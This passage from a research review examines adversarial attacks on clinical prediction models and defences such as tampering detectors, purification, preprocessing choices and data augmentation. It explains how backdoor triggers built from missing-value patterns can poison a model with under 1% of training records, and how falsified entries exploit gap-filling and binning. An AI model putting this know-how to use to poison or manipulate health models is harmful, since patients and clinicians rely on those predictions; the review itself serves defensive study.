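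On 100 records, the denoiser did better than SmoothGrad on all three measures. The first is the number of most influential entries that match the attacker's target, divided by the number that match the original explanation. The second is the same calculation done hour by hour, with more weight given to the hours that matter most. The third is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the contributions have moved along the timeline. Razmi Marani reports an improvement of 0.4 over SmoothGrad on the first measure.

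The attack in this experiment never changed the model's predictions, so the experiment tested only whether the denoiser protects explanations. The closest evidence on predictions comes from RADAR's repair step, which achieved a much smaller gain. Razmi Marani also compared rebuilt attacked records with rebuilt originals. An autoencoder that made all patients look alike would do well in this comparison, so a hospital would need to check separately that rebuilding preserves the explanations of genuine records.

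### Diffusion models as denoisers

Image researchers now often use diffusion models for this kind of repair, which they call adversarial purification. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. The defence adds enough noise to an input to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove the noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the method for images. It is attractive mainly because it can handle unfamiliar attacks and doesn't require retraining the classifier. Earlier purifiers had the same advantages but usually did worse than adversarial training, especially against attackers who knew about the defence.

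*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (2024) applies diffusion purification to network traffic, and *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) applies purification to text. No one appears to have published a test of a diffusion purifier on health records.

Two results from image research suggest what such a test should check. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), a purifier's robust accuracy fell from 89% to 69% on a different but closely related set of images. Some of that drop may be due to the second set having 100 classes instead of ten. Still, a purifier trained at one hospital could treat another hospital's normal coding habits as noise. Diffusion purifiers are also hard to attack and to evaluate because their output varies from run to run. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on one took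 two days on two powerful graphics processors, so a purifier that survives a quick attack may still be weak.

Medical codes are harder to denoise, because a code can't be slightly noisy. The nearest equivalent would be to blank out some codes and have a model fill them in from the rest of the history. This might undo a false substitution, but it could also replace a rare, correct diagnosis with a common one, so patients with unusual diseases would be the most likely to lose information.

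### Newer detectors

Another way to detect tampering is to compare two parts of the record that an attacker is unlikely to change together. *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, 2022) does this with a detector called MATCH. One neural network processes the discharge summary, and another processes 90 vital signs and laboratory values from the last 120 hours in hospital. MATCH converts both networks' internal representations into a common form and learns to make them agree for genuine patients. If they disagree by more than a set threshold, it flags the record.

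Wang tested MATCH on a language model that predicts readmission within 30 days from the discharge summary. One attack replaced words with synonyms and the other introduced misspellings. When the attacks could change up to 16% of the words, MATCH detected more than 60% of the altered summaries from each attack. It also flagged about 20% of unaltered summaries at the setting used for synonyms and 30% at the setting used for misspellings. Running a spelling check first made the misspelling attack easy to detect but helped little against synonyms.

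Like RADAR, MATCH reversed the prediction for each flagged record. Under the synonym attack, this raised the model's accuracy from 40.7% to 52.5%, which is still poor for a prediction with two possible outcomes. Adversarial training reached only 43.5%. The model's accuracy on unaltered summaries was 67.2%.

The design relies on the measurements being genuine, which is sometimes a reasonable assumption because a person who can edit a note can't always edit the laboratory system. Comparing dialysis reports with creatinine readings might have helped with the false reports in Germany, since real dialysis lowers creatinine and readings that never fell would have looked suspicious. The comparison would not help if the same person could enter both the reports and the readings.

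In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) address a different problem. Patients vary so much that an attacked record may resemble another patient's genuine one. They simulate attacks on every patient and group the patients by how strongly the attack affects their measurements. They then train the detector only on the less affected group, using both genuine and attacked versions of the data. On MIMIC data, this group contained 889 of 13,000 patients.

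Across three datasets, four attacks and five types of detector, this method found about 71% of the attacked measurements from the more affected patients, compared with 65% for detectors trained conventionally on everyone's genuine data. Detection was about as good for the less affected patients, at 72%, so leaving the more affected patients out of training did not disadvantage them on average.

However, the attacks were not a very demanding test. Each changed a single vital sign, and none was designed to evade the detector. On the MIMIC data, altered pacemaker rates were set between 150 and 200 beats per minute, although the highest rate in the dataset was 130. A simple upper limit would have caught every altered rate.

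### How many alarms are real?

A hospital can't judge whether a detector is usable from its detection rate alone. Nearly all of the hospital's records are presumably genuine, so the false alarm rate matters too. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) points out that the developers of a prominent explanation-based image detector tested it only on adversarial examples, so they could not count false alarms.

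RADAR's thresholds allow a rough estimate of how many genuine records it flags. If each of its three tests passes 95% of genuine records, RADAR flags 5% of them when the same records fail all three tests, and about 14% (1 − 0.95³) when the tests are independent. The table assumes that a hospital has 100,000 records, that someone has altered one in every 1,000, and that RADAR detects 90% of the altered records. The table also includes the SHAP-based network, assuming that its 77% accuracy applies equally to genuine and altered records, and MATCH at its setting for synonyms.

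| Detector | Altered records flagged (of 100) | Genuine records flagged (of 99,900) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR, tests overlap completely | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| RADAR, tests independent | 90 | 14,248 | 0.6% |
| SHAP values with small network | 77 | 22,977 | 0.3% |
| MATCH | 60 | 19,980 | 0.3% |

At least 98 of every 100 alarms would therefore be false, so an alarm would not justify accusing anyone of fraud, rejecting a record or reversing a prediction. Elnawawy and colleagues also cite hospital research that links frequent false alarms to slower responses to later, real alarms.

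The detectors could still help auditors decide which records to check. If RADAR's tests overlapped completely, checking all 5,085 flagged records would uncover 90 altered ones, whereas checking the same number at random would uncover about five. Some false alarms would also reveal typing errors or patients for whom the model is unreliable. The rate of one altered record in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows how often people falsify records to influence a model. If the rate were one in 100, between 6% and 15% of RADAR's alarms would be for altered records.

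If one in 1,000 records were altered, RADAR would have to detect 90% of the altered records and flag no more than 0.09% of genuine ones for half of its alarms to be real. One detector in Elnawawy and colleagues' study, MAD-GAN, may have had a false-alarm rate that low. In a white-box test, 99.96% of its alarms were correct. If that test contained equal numbers of genuine and attacked measurements, MAD-GAN flagged at most four in every 10,000 genuine ones. Other detectors in that test were far less precise. Only 39% of the alarms from a nearest-neighbour detector were correct after the new training method, down from 60% before. MAD-GAN's result is promising, but it needs confirming with attacks that keep every value within the range seen in real patients.

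## How does preprocessing change a model's vulnerability?

Every clinical prediction model already has a preprocessing pipeline, whose rules determine which changes to a record reach the model and at what size. The German transplant doctors exploited one such rule, the fixed creatinine value for patients on dialysis. Other rules can hinder an attacker. For example, grouping codes into broad categories hides some substitutions from the model.

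No published experiment appears to test how filling in missing values, binning, grouping codes or selecting inputs changes the success rate of attacks on a clinical prediction model. The arguments for each step therefore rely on worked examples and on experiments that used images, other kinds of tables, or health records without an attacker.

### Scaling and clipping

Measurements come in different units, so most pipelines first put them on a common scale. Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest values in the training data:

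$$\tilde{x}=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

When each feature is scaled by its range, an attack budget of 0.1 allows a change of a tenth of that range. If potassium runs from 2 to 8 mmol/L, the allowed change is 0.6 mmol/L, enough to turn a normal 4.6 into a raised 5.2. If heart rate runs from 0 to 300 beats per minute, the allowed change is 30. Many researchers divide by the standard deviation instead. With standard deviations of 0.6 mmol/L for potassium and 18 beats per minute for heart rate, the same budget would allow changes of only 0.06 mmol/L and 1.8 beats per minute. Two models that both withstand a budget of 0.1 may therefore have been tested against attacks of very different sizes if their data were scaled differently.

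Errors in the training data can also widen the range. If creatinine runs from 0.2 to 10 mg/dl, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of about 1 mg/dl. If someone typed 24 instead of 2.4, the same budget allows a change of about 2.4 mg/dl.

Scaling offers no protection against a falsified entry, since a false value passes through the formula just as a true one does. What it changes is the meaning of the budget, and several researchers have looked for a better measure. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, point out that a patient's height should stay constant during a stay in intensive care, while blood pressure can vary a lot. They measure a change by its Mahalanobis distance:

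$$d(t)=\sqrt{t^{\top}C^{-1}t}$$

Here t is the change to one measurement over 48 hours, and C is a matrix of how much that measurement normally varies at each hour and how its values at different hours vary together. An unusual pattern of change has a large distance even if each step is small. Rescaling the measurement changes both t and C, so the distance stays the same. Joe and colleagues allowed a distance of up to 2 per measurement, whereas random noise over 48 hours has an average distance of 6.89. Razmi and colleagues make the related objection that capping the largest single change ignores trends over time.

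*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that the budget for tabular data should be the attacker's cost, because similarity matters less in tables than in images and some false records are worth far more to an attacker than others. The liver allocation case fits this view well. A false dialysis report took little effort as long as nobody checked it, and it could move a patient up the waiting list. Altering a series of laboratory results by tiny amounts might be a smaller numerical change but require access to another computer system.

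Clipping replaces any value outside a plausible range with the nearest limit. It reduces the effect of impossible entries and, if done before scaling, keeps them from stretching the range used for scaling. It does not correct false values inside the plausible range, such as a potassium of 5.2 that should be 4.6. It can also make a gross error look like a real emergency. If someone types 240 instead of 2.4 for creatinine and the upper limit is 15, the model receives 15, which indicates severe kidney failure. The pipeline could treat the entry as missing instead, but the outcome would then depend on how it fills in missing values.

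### Binning

Binning replaces a value with the interval that contains it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives an example with ten levels between 0 and 1, in which 0.72 and 0.75 receive the same code. An attacker who moves a value from 0.72 to 0.75 therefore achieves nothing, but an equally small change from 0.79 to 0.82 moves a value into the next bin.

If values are spread evenly across bins 0.1 wide and every value rises by 0.03, about 70% stay in their bins and the other 30% move up a full bin, or 0.1. The average shift is still 0.03, but binning has made the effect of small errors rarer and larger. That trade-off may be good for random errors. It is worse against an attacker who can look for values near an edge, because changing each of those produces a shift more than three times the size of the change. In a grid of 912 evenly spread measurements,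 about 270 would be close enough to an edge for a rise of 0.03 to move them into the next bin. Sun and colleagues' attack needed only about 27 changes for many patients, although some of those were as large as 0.15 of the range, which is always enough to cross an edge when bins are 0.1 wide.

A further weakness of deciles, which the ETHOS software uses, is that they are narrow where values are common and wide where values are rare. If a tenth of all potassium values lay between 4.0 and 4.1, a harmless difference of 0.1 could change the bin. The top decile might put 5.3 and 7.5 in the same bin, even though 7.5 is an emergency.

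### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding is a form of binning that image researchers once hoped would stop attacks altogether. It turns each value into a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for larger values. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to disrupt the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks, which they blamed for adversarial examples. On small colour photographs, a network with this encoding classified 50% of images correctly under attack. Adding adversarial training raised that to 80%.

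*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that the encoding had mainly disrupted the attack's search. An attack normally follows the gradient, but the encoding is a step function, which is flat everywhere except at its jumps and so has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but replaced it with a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient. Under this attack, accuracy fell from 50% to 0% without adversarial training and from 80% to 30% with it. Adversarial training alone kept about half the images correct, so adding the encoding had made the model more vulnerable.

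Images altered to fool a different model had reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the network had reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the full-access attack must have been failing for technical reasons. This was a warning sign of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that attacks follow but doesn't remove the weakness.

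Plain rounding has had mixed results. Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the number of brightness levels in images from 256 to four and reported that accuracy under attack was only 1 to 2% lower than on clean images. But Athalye and colleagues had already defeated a similar reduction by ignoring the rounding step when calculating the gradient. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also found rounding unlikely to protect colour photographs. Rounding must be coarser to absorb larger changes, but coarser rounding starts to merge images from different classes.

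Laboratory values have the same problem, since patients with different outcomes often have similar results. Hiding the gradient would not stop a staff member who re-enters a value and watches the risk score, because they can do this without the gradient.

### Grouping codes

Researchers often shorten the list of inputs with the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), which sorts thousands of diagnosis codes into fewer than 300 categories. MedAttacker, the black-box attack on coded histories, may replace a code only with another from the same CCS category. Ye and colleagues give the example of 724.2 (low back pain) and 723.8 (a neck complaint), which both fall under spondylosis.

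A model that received only the categories could not distinguish these two records. Let g be the step that replaces each code with its category, f the model, and S(x) the set of records that the attacker can reach from record x. Every permitted substitution stays within a category, so:

$$g(x')=g(x)\quad\text{and therefore}\quad f(g(x'))=f(g(x))\quad\text{for every }x'\in S(x)$$

Under the rules of the attack, the prediction stays the same however many substitutions the attacker makes, provided the pipeline and the attacker use the same version of CCS. Nobody appears to have run MedAttacker against a model trained on categories, but an experiment could only confirm this. However, if a visit already contains both back codes, replacing one with the other creates a duplicate, and a pipeline that removes duplicates before counting the codes in each category would count one instead of two. Recording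 only whether each category is present avoids this problem.

Replacing diagnosis codes with CCS categories removes clinical detail. The heart-failure data in Ye and colleagues' experiment contained 8,692 codes, so each category would replace about 30 of them on average. CCS puts uncomplicated type 1 and type 2 diabetes together, although the two affect different patients and need different treatment. In Ye and colleagues' example patient, the attack replaced alcohol abuse with alcohol dependence in remission, and a model using categories would lose that distinction in unaltered records too. How much accuracy the model loses depends on the disease. The loss may be small where the model has too few patients to learn what each rare code means.

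Grouping codes would also remove some non-malicious differences in how clinics code a condition, as long as the codes they use belong to the same category.

Additions, deletions and substitutions across categories still reach the model. Deleting heart failure (I50.9) from the invented patient's last two visits also removes its whole category from those visits. SurvAttack, by Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, can also add and remove codes, so it would lose only some of its possible edits, and its search would move on to those that change a category.

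Grouping inputs into wide bins leaves an incentive to cross a bin's edge, and people with a financial motive already act on it. Medicare's payment formula for private plans groups diagnosis codes into condition categories, which work like wide bins. A coder gains nothing by swapping codes within a category but has reason to look for a code that adds a new category. MedPAC estimates that heavier coding raises the plans' risk scores despite the grouping.

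### Filling gaps

The way a pipeline fills gaps determines how far a false value spreads. The invented patient had a creatinine of 2.1 at hour 0 and 2.4 at hour 5, with no measurements in between. Suppose someone enters 1.1 instead of 2.1 at hour 0. The table shows the effect on the six hourly values under three common rules for filling gaps.

| Rule for filling gaps | Hours changed | Total change (mg/dl) |
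|---|---|---|
| Average of the training data | 1 | 1.0 |
| Patient's own average | 5 | 3.0 |
| Last value carried forward | 5 | 5.0 |

One false entry therefore changes the grid five times as much under the last rule as under the first. A researcher who filled the gaps and then tested the model against total changes of up to 1.0 would have missed this attack, even though it required only one edit.

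Carrying the last value forward is a common way to fill in missing values. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard pipeline for MIMIC-III that does this and uses a fixed default, such as 59 for diastolic blood pressure, when there is no earlier value. The usual justification is that vital signs rarely change much within a short period, but gaps in laboratory results can be long. In the data used in *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026), half of the intervals between consecutive laboratory measurements were at least five hours, and the longest was 326 hours.

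Siddappa and colleagues studied the effect of filling in missing values when there is no attacker. Using records of 40,336 intensive-care patients, with 72% of the values missing, they trained the same kind of boosted-tree model to predict sepsis with each of nine filling methods, and also with the model's built-in handling of missing values. Each version flagged the 10% of test patients it rated at highest risk.

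Eight of the nine methods estimate missing values from the training data or from the patient's other values. In 22 of the 28 pairs of these eight methods, the two resulting models distinguished patients with and without sepsis about equally well, but between 14% and 32% of the patients on one model's list were missing from the other's. Carrying the last value forward gave the list that differed most, by about four patients in ten from every other method's. This method also best distinguished patients with sepsis from those without.

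Some of this disagreement is ordinary noise. The two methods that agreed most used the same kind of autoencoder and differed mainly in their random noise, yet their lists still differed by 14%. Most of the patients who moved on or off a list did not have sepsis, so the number of true cases flagged changed little. Still, many patients were so close to the cut-off that the values filled in for missing data determined whether they triggered an alert, and a falsified value could presumably have the same effect.

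In four patients chosen as clear examples, the predicted risk stayed high for many hours when the pipeline carried old values forward, but fell with two other methods. Siddappa and colleagues suggest that an earlier abnormal value kept the risk high. The high prediction could reflect a real illness that doctors had stopped measuring, or an outdated result. They did not test which was true. A false value would persist in the same way.

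An attacker can also create missing data. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who hides some of the training data, without altering any values, to make an important variable look irrelevant. In a simple illustration, hiding one variable in 8.4% of the cases made a logistic regression give it almost no weight, while accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

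They then attacked linear and logistic regression on four datasets on house prices, wine, credit and diabetes. When the attacker knew how the developer would handle missing values, the attack made the target variable statistically insignificant every time, whereas hiding the same number of values at random never did. Filling gaps with the average seemed easiest to exploit, since the attack needed fewer missing values. MICE, which repeatedly predicts each incomplete variable from the others, was the most robust method but still failed on the diabetes and credit data.

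None of this work used hospital records, and the attacker needed access to the training data. But the attack would be hard to spot in a hospital, where most values are missing anyway. Digital signatures on laboratory results can show whether someone has altered a result, but not whether someone has left one out.

### Missing values as information

Doctors order tests when they are worried, so the absence of a test is informative. Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) found in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles* that the presence of a laboratory test could predict death better than its result. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, a model that received only how often staff took each measurement and how often it was missing predicted death with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for a model with the actual values.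 The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

Many pipelines add missingness indicators, which mark each value as measured or filled in. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 30,862 periods in which hospital patients had a central venous catheter, 970 of which led to a bloodstream infection. Filling gaps with fixed values and adding indicators gave an AUC of up to 0.782, compared with 0.776 for filling gaps with the median or most common value and 0.768 for estimating missing values by regression. Gao and colleagues warn that the advantage may disappear if recording habits change.

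The indicators also let people influence the prediction without entering anything false. Ordering an unnecessary test, or leaving out a necessary one, changes the model's input directly. Even a policy change not meant to affect the model, such as a new panel of routine blood tests, could shift the predictions for a whole ward.

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a weakness in the model during training. The attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training records and labels those records with the outcome they want the model to predict. The trained model works normally on ordinary records but predicts that outcome whenever the trigger is present.

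Joe and colleagues published the first backdoor attack on health records in 2021, using measurements from 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III and models that predict death. The trigger slightly altered the measured values and left missing values untouched. With less than 5% of the training records poisoned, the attack succeeded on average 97% of the time against logistic regression, a simple neural network and an LSTM. The LSTM was somewhat more resistant. The attacker did not need to know how the hospital filled in missing values. The success rate was higher in a hypothetical version where the attacker knew the method and could also alter the filled-in values.

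The 2022 attack used the pattern of missing values as the trigger. The attacker trained an autoencoder on genuine patterns to make the trigger resemble them. Against the simplest of the four models tested, poisoning 0.4% of the training records was enough for a 98% success rate, whereas the earlier attack had needed 3%. With 2% of the training records poisoned, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by up to 0.45 on records with the trigger but by only about 0.01 on ordinary ones, so a routine check of the model's performance would show little sign of the attack.

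These results cast doubt on Chang and colleagues' conjecture that varied inputs would make disease-risk models harder to backdoor, at least for models that use vital signs and laboratory values. They also show that a simple model isn't necessarily safe.

Joe and colleagues note that the missing-value attack should be weaker against a model without indicators. In Gao and colleagues' data, leaving the indicators out and filling missing values with the median would have lowered AUC by only 0.006, which seems a reasonable loss where an outsider can influence the training data. But leaving them out may not remove all the information. If a pipeline fills every missing diastolic pressure with exactly 59, a boosted-tree model can learn that 59 usually means "not measured".

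### Time windows and shorter histories

Many pipelines summarise several measurements in one number, and the choice of summary affects how vulnerable the model is. The invented patient's heart rates over six hours were 112, 108, 110, 104 and 101, with one hour missing. Suppose someone enters the 101 as 131.

| Summary | True record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 107 | 113 |
| Median | 108 | 110 |
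| Highest | 112 | 131 |
| Latest | 101 | 131 |

When repeated measurements are summarised as one value, the median is the most resistant to false entries and the latest value is the least. Pipelines often use the more vulnerable summaries because they can be clinically important. A single high temperature, for example, may be the first sign of an infection. Gao and colleagues used each patient's highest temperature and latest pH. The standard MIMIC-III pipeline keeps the latest value within each hour, so a false entry at the end of an hour replaces every genuine one from that hour. Averages and medians also give little protection when there are few measurements. With only two creatinine readings, changing one shifts both the average and the median by half as much.

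A similar choice arises after the prediction. Siddappa and colleagues scored each patient by the highest predicted risk in any hour, to imitate an alarm that sounds as soon as the risk crosses a threshold. This rule makes it much easier for an attacker to make a patient look sicker than healthier, because raising the risk above the threshold in a single hour sets off the alarm, while suppressing it requires lowering the risk in every hour that would have triggered it.

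Cutting a patient's history to recent visits leaves an attacker fewer visits to alter. MedAttacker overturned more predictions when it could alter 40 visits instead of 20, and Ye and colleagues recommend restricting access to records. However, the model in their experiment still used the whole history, so the results do not show whether giving it fewer visits would change its vulnerability.

A shorter history could make an attack easier. Removing heart failure from the invented patient's record takes two deletions, one in each of her last two visits. If the model used only the last visit, one deletion would be enough. Her high blood pressure would be missing even without an attack, because nobody recorded it at that visit. Older visits give the model some protection by repeating important diagnoses. A pipeline that discards them leaves fewer entries to attack, but it also loses this protection.

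### Choosing inputs and keeping them secret

A hospital could also remove the inputs that are easiest to falsify. Developers usually select inputs for their predictive value. Gao and colleagues, for example, used LASSO, a regression method that drops less useful variables, to choose their 21 inputs. Developers who also wanted to protect the model would consider who can write each entry, whether that person benefits from a particular prediction, and whether anyone checks the entry.

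Feature selection remains largely untested as a defence against falsified inputs. In Balendran and colleagues' review, feature selection was a concern in 33% of the applications that used measurements derived from images and 22% of those that used genetic or other molecular data. Much of this work tests whether a method chooses the same inputs in different samples, which provides little evidence about resistance to falsification. Removing inputs can also make a model more vulnerable, because it then relies more heavily on those that remain.

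Keeping the preprocessing pipeline secret offers limited protection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested a defence that secretly changed which parts of a file the model received. Attacks prepared on the public version of the model then succeeded much less often, but nearly all succeeded again once the attacker made larger changes than the model was trained on. A hospital that adapts a public model with its own rules for binning values and filling gaps may get a similar benefit against outsiders. It would get much less against its own staff, who may know the rules or can learn their effects by watching the risk score.

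Removing a suspect input usually has a drawback, as the liver score shows. Without the dialysis rule, false reports of dialysis would have had no effect. But dialysis lowers creatinine, so the score would also have underestimated the risk of every patient who really needed dialysis.

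## Does data augmentation make these models more robust?

Data augmentation is meant to teach a model to ignore details that shouldn't affect its prediction. It can help with random gaps and errors, although the evidence from health records is mixed. It offers little protection against deliberately harmful changes unless developers combine it with adversarial training.

### Noise, deletions and reordering

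The simplest augmentation for measurements is to add random noise. If a creatinine of 2.4 sometimes appears in training as 2.3 or 2.5, always with the same outcome, the model learns to ignore differences of that size. The noise must stay smaller than the differences that matter clinically, which vary by type of measurement.

The usual way to augment codes is to delete some at random. *Hi-BEHRT* (2021), a transformer for long patient histories, does this in pre-training, the early stage where a model learns the general structure of records. Half the time, the method cuts a history down to a random stretch. It then hides each remaining entry with a probability of 20%. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) describes a similar method for hospital diagnoses, which drops whole visits and then blanks out some of the codes in the rest. In the first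 ten rounds of training, this method keeps at least 70% of each patient's visits.

Deleting entries from training records teaches a model not to depend on any single entry. If the invented patient's heart failure code is deleted from her last visit, the model can still use the code from the visit before. This helps prepare the model for omissions such as her unrecorded high blood pressure. But a code that appears only once may be the only sign of a serious disease, and a model trained on records with such codes deleted may give them too little weight.

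Some methods insert wrong codes as well. *Bidirectional Representation Learning from Transformers using Multimodal Electronic Health Record Data* (2020) pre-trains a model for predicting depression by altering 15% of the codes and replacing a tenth of those, or 1.5% of all codes, with random ones. The model has to predict the original codes, which teaches it to discount codes that don't fit their context. Codes drawn at random from the whole dictionary are often easier to recognise as wrong than MedAttacker's substitutes, which come from the same clinical category as the original code.

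*Data augmentation method for modeling health records* (2024) takes the more cautious approach of shuffling the codes within each visit while keeping diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions in separate groups. The model learns to ignore the order of the codes, which has no clinical meaning. Shuffling adds no false information that could mislead the model, but it also doesn't train the model on records with false or missing codes.

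### Blending patients and inventing new ones

Mixup creates a new training record by blending two patients and their outcomes:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.7, the invented patient died with a creatinine of 2.4, and the other patient survived with a creatinine of 0.9. If death counts as 1 and survival as 0, the blend has a creatinine of 1.95 and an outcome of 0.7. The model learns to change its prediction gradually between patients and to ignore quirks that would make the prediction jump. *Empirical Study of Mix-based Data Augmentation Methods in Physiological Time Series Data* (2023) points out that mixup needs no expertise in the field. That is also a weakness with codes, because mixup can create values that no real patient has, such as 0.7 of a heart-failure diagnosis. A related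 method, CutMix, takes each value whole from one patient or the other, which avoids fractions but can still create impossible combinations, such as a pregnancy code in a man's record.

SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates synthetic patients by blending the records of two similar patients who both had the rare outcome, such as death. Developers use it when deaths are so rare that a model could predict survival for everyone and still be right most of the time. However, a model trained on the added records doesn't learn how rare the outcome is. Suppose 5% of patients die and the developers add synthetic deaths until half the training records are deaths. This multiplies the odds of death by 19, so a patient whose true risk is 5% receives a prediction of about 50%, and one whose true risk is 20% receives about 83%.

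In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested SMOTE and two simpler ways of balancing the data on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. SMOTE lowered the AUC by 0.01 on average, so the models became slightly worse at ranking patients. All three methods made the predicted risks less accurate. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found less harm from SMOTE. On five public datasets, it distorted the probabilities from tree-based models only slightly, and recalibrating the predictions largely corrected this. Deleting common cases to balance the data did much more harm. For clinical models, Andersen and colleagues' evidence is stronger because it covers more kinds of model and real clinical tasks.

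Some reported benefits of SMOTE may also come from faulty tests. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* that 37% of applications create the synthetic records before splitting the data into training and test sets. Some training records are then partly derived from test patients' records, which makes the model look better than it is.

SMOTE can change which attacks succeed, even though it doesn't imitate errors or attacks. It raises predicted risks, so if the alarm threshold stays the same, an attacker will find it harder to suppress the alarm for a dying patient and easier to trigger it for a healthy one.

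Generative models produce entirely new patients that resemble the real ones. Training on them should make a prediction model less likely to overfit to the few real patients in a small dataset. According to *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples* (2025), the benefit is greatest for datasets with few patients and a low initial AUC, and no generator is consistently best. *Improving post-operative discharge destination prediction of geriatric patients with generative data augmentation* (2026) reports a substantial improvement for logistic regression but little or none for random forests and TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. For coded histories, adding synthetic patients from *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) to the real ones modestly improved logistic regression on all four tasks. All three studies measured these gains on unaltered records.

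### Ordinary gaps and errors

Whether randomly deleting entries during training helps a model handle incomplete records depends on the model. *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* (2026) presents an autoencoder for intensive-care data that already have many gaps. Hiding another 25% of the entries at random during training gave the best results on two prediction tasks in MIMIC-IV.

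*MissPath-FM* (2026), a method for filling gaps in time series, also trains on randomly incomplete data, with 10% to 70% of the values hidden. When its developers trained the two strongest competing methods the same way, one performed the same or slightly worse in all six tests. The other had mixed results, and its average error on electricity data with long gaps rose from 0.34 to 0.54. These tests measured how accurately the methods filled gaps, so they are only indirect evidence about clinical predictions.

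The gaps in real health records are informative, and deleting more values at random obscures that information. This could make the model less accurate, but it could also make its predictions harder to influence by ordering or leaving out a test.

Ruan, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care*, tested the effect of errors in the values by randomly corrupting 5% to 20% of the structured data for 38,468 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III and 71,082 surgical patients in Singapore. Their own model, which also reads clinical notes, lost accuracy more slowly than most of the others as the corruption increased. Without the notes, it behaved much like the models that used only structured data. This advantage was clearer in Singapore, where about 15% of the notes were missing, compared with about 65% in MIMIC-III. The notes therefore protected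 the model without any augmentation, though they would probably help less against someone who could edit both the notes and the structured data.

Training on realistic errors has helped language-model agents that search hospital records to answer questions. In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), errors in the records or questions reduced the agents' average success rate from 62.2% to 37.9%. Training in the same environment improved their performance, and the gains carried over to five other sets of tests. Answering questions differs from predicting risk, but the result suggests that the choice of errors matters.

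### Why random practice misses chosen changes

A simple calculation shows why a model can withstand accidental errors and still fail against a deliberate attack. In the standard case from the MedAttacker experiment, an attacker can reach about 85 codes, change five of them and choose from ten substitutes for each. Suppose a patient's prediction flips only when three particular codes change. The probability that five random positions include those three is

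$$\frac{5\times4\times3}{85\times84\times83}\approx\frac{1}{9{,}900}$$

or about once in 10,000 draws. If each of the three codes also needs one particular substitute, the probability falls by another factor of 1,000, to about once in 10 million. A model that sees 50 randomly altered versions of the record during training will almost certainly never meet that combination.

This shows the difficulty but doesn't measure it, because many other combinations may also be harmful. There are about 3.3 trillion ways to substitute five of the 85 codes. If one in a million of them flips the prediction, 3.3 million combinations are harmful, but 50 random versions have only about a one in 20,000 chance of including any of them. MedAttacker's random baseline flipped about 1% of predictions. If 1% of a patient's combinations were harmful, 50 random versions would include at least one about 39% of the time.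 The rate presumably varies a lot between patients and is higher for those whose predictions are already close to the boundary.

Training on random substitutions could still help indirectly, because the model also learns from other patients. Any one substitution appears in about 0.6% of the randomly altered records, so among 1,000 patients who have the code it replaces, the model would see it about six times in each round of training. If the model learned to ignore each of the three substitutions separately, it might also withstand them together. But a neural network's response to a combination of codes can't always be predicted from its responses to the individual codes.

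Measurements have a similar problem. If a risk score simply added up the 912 measurements in the intensive-care grid, changing each one by 0.1 in a random direction would typically move the score by about 3 (0.1 × √912), because most of the changes would cancel out. An attacker who chose the directions could move it by 91. To have the same typical effect, random noise would have to be 30 times larger, or 3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would obscure the measurements.

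### Synthetic patients under attack

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested augmentation as a defence against deliberate attacks, with and without adversarial training. One of their five datasets, WiDS, contains 186 features for each of 91,713 intensive-care patients, 8.6% of whom died. They tried six augmentation methods, CutMix and five generative models, on each of five kinds of neural network. Each batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic patients.

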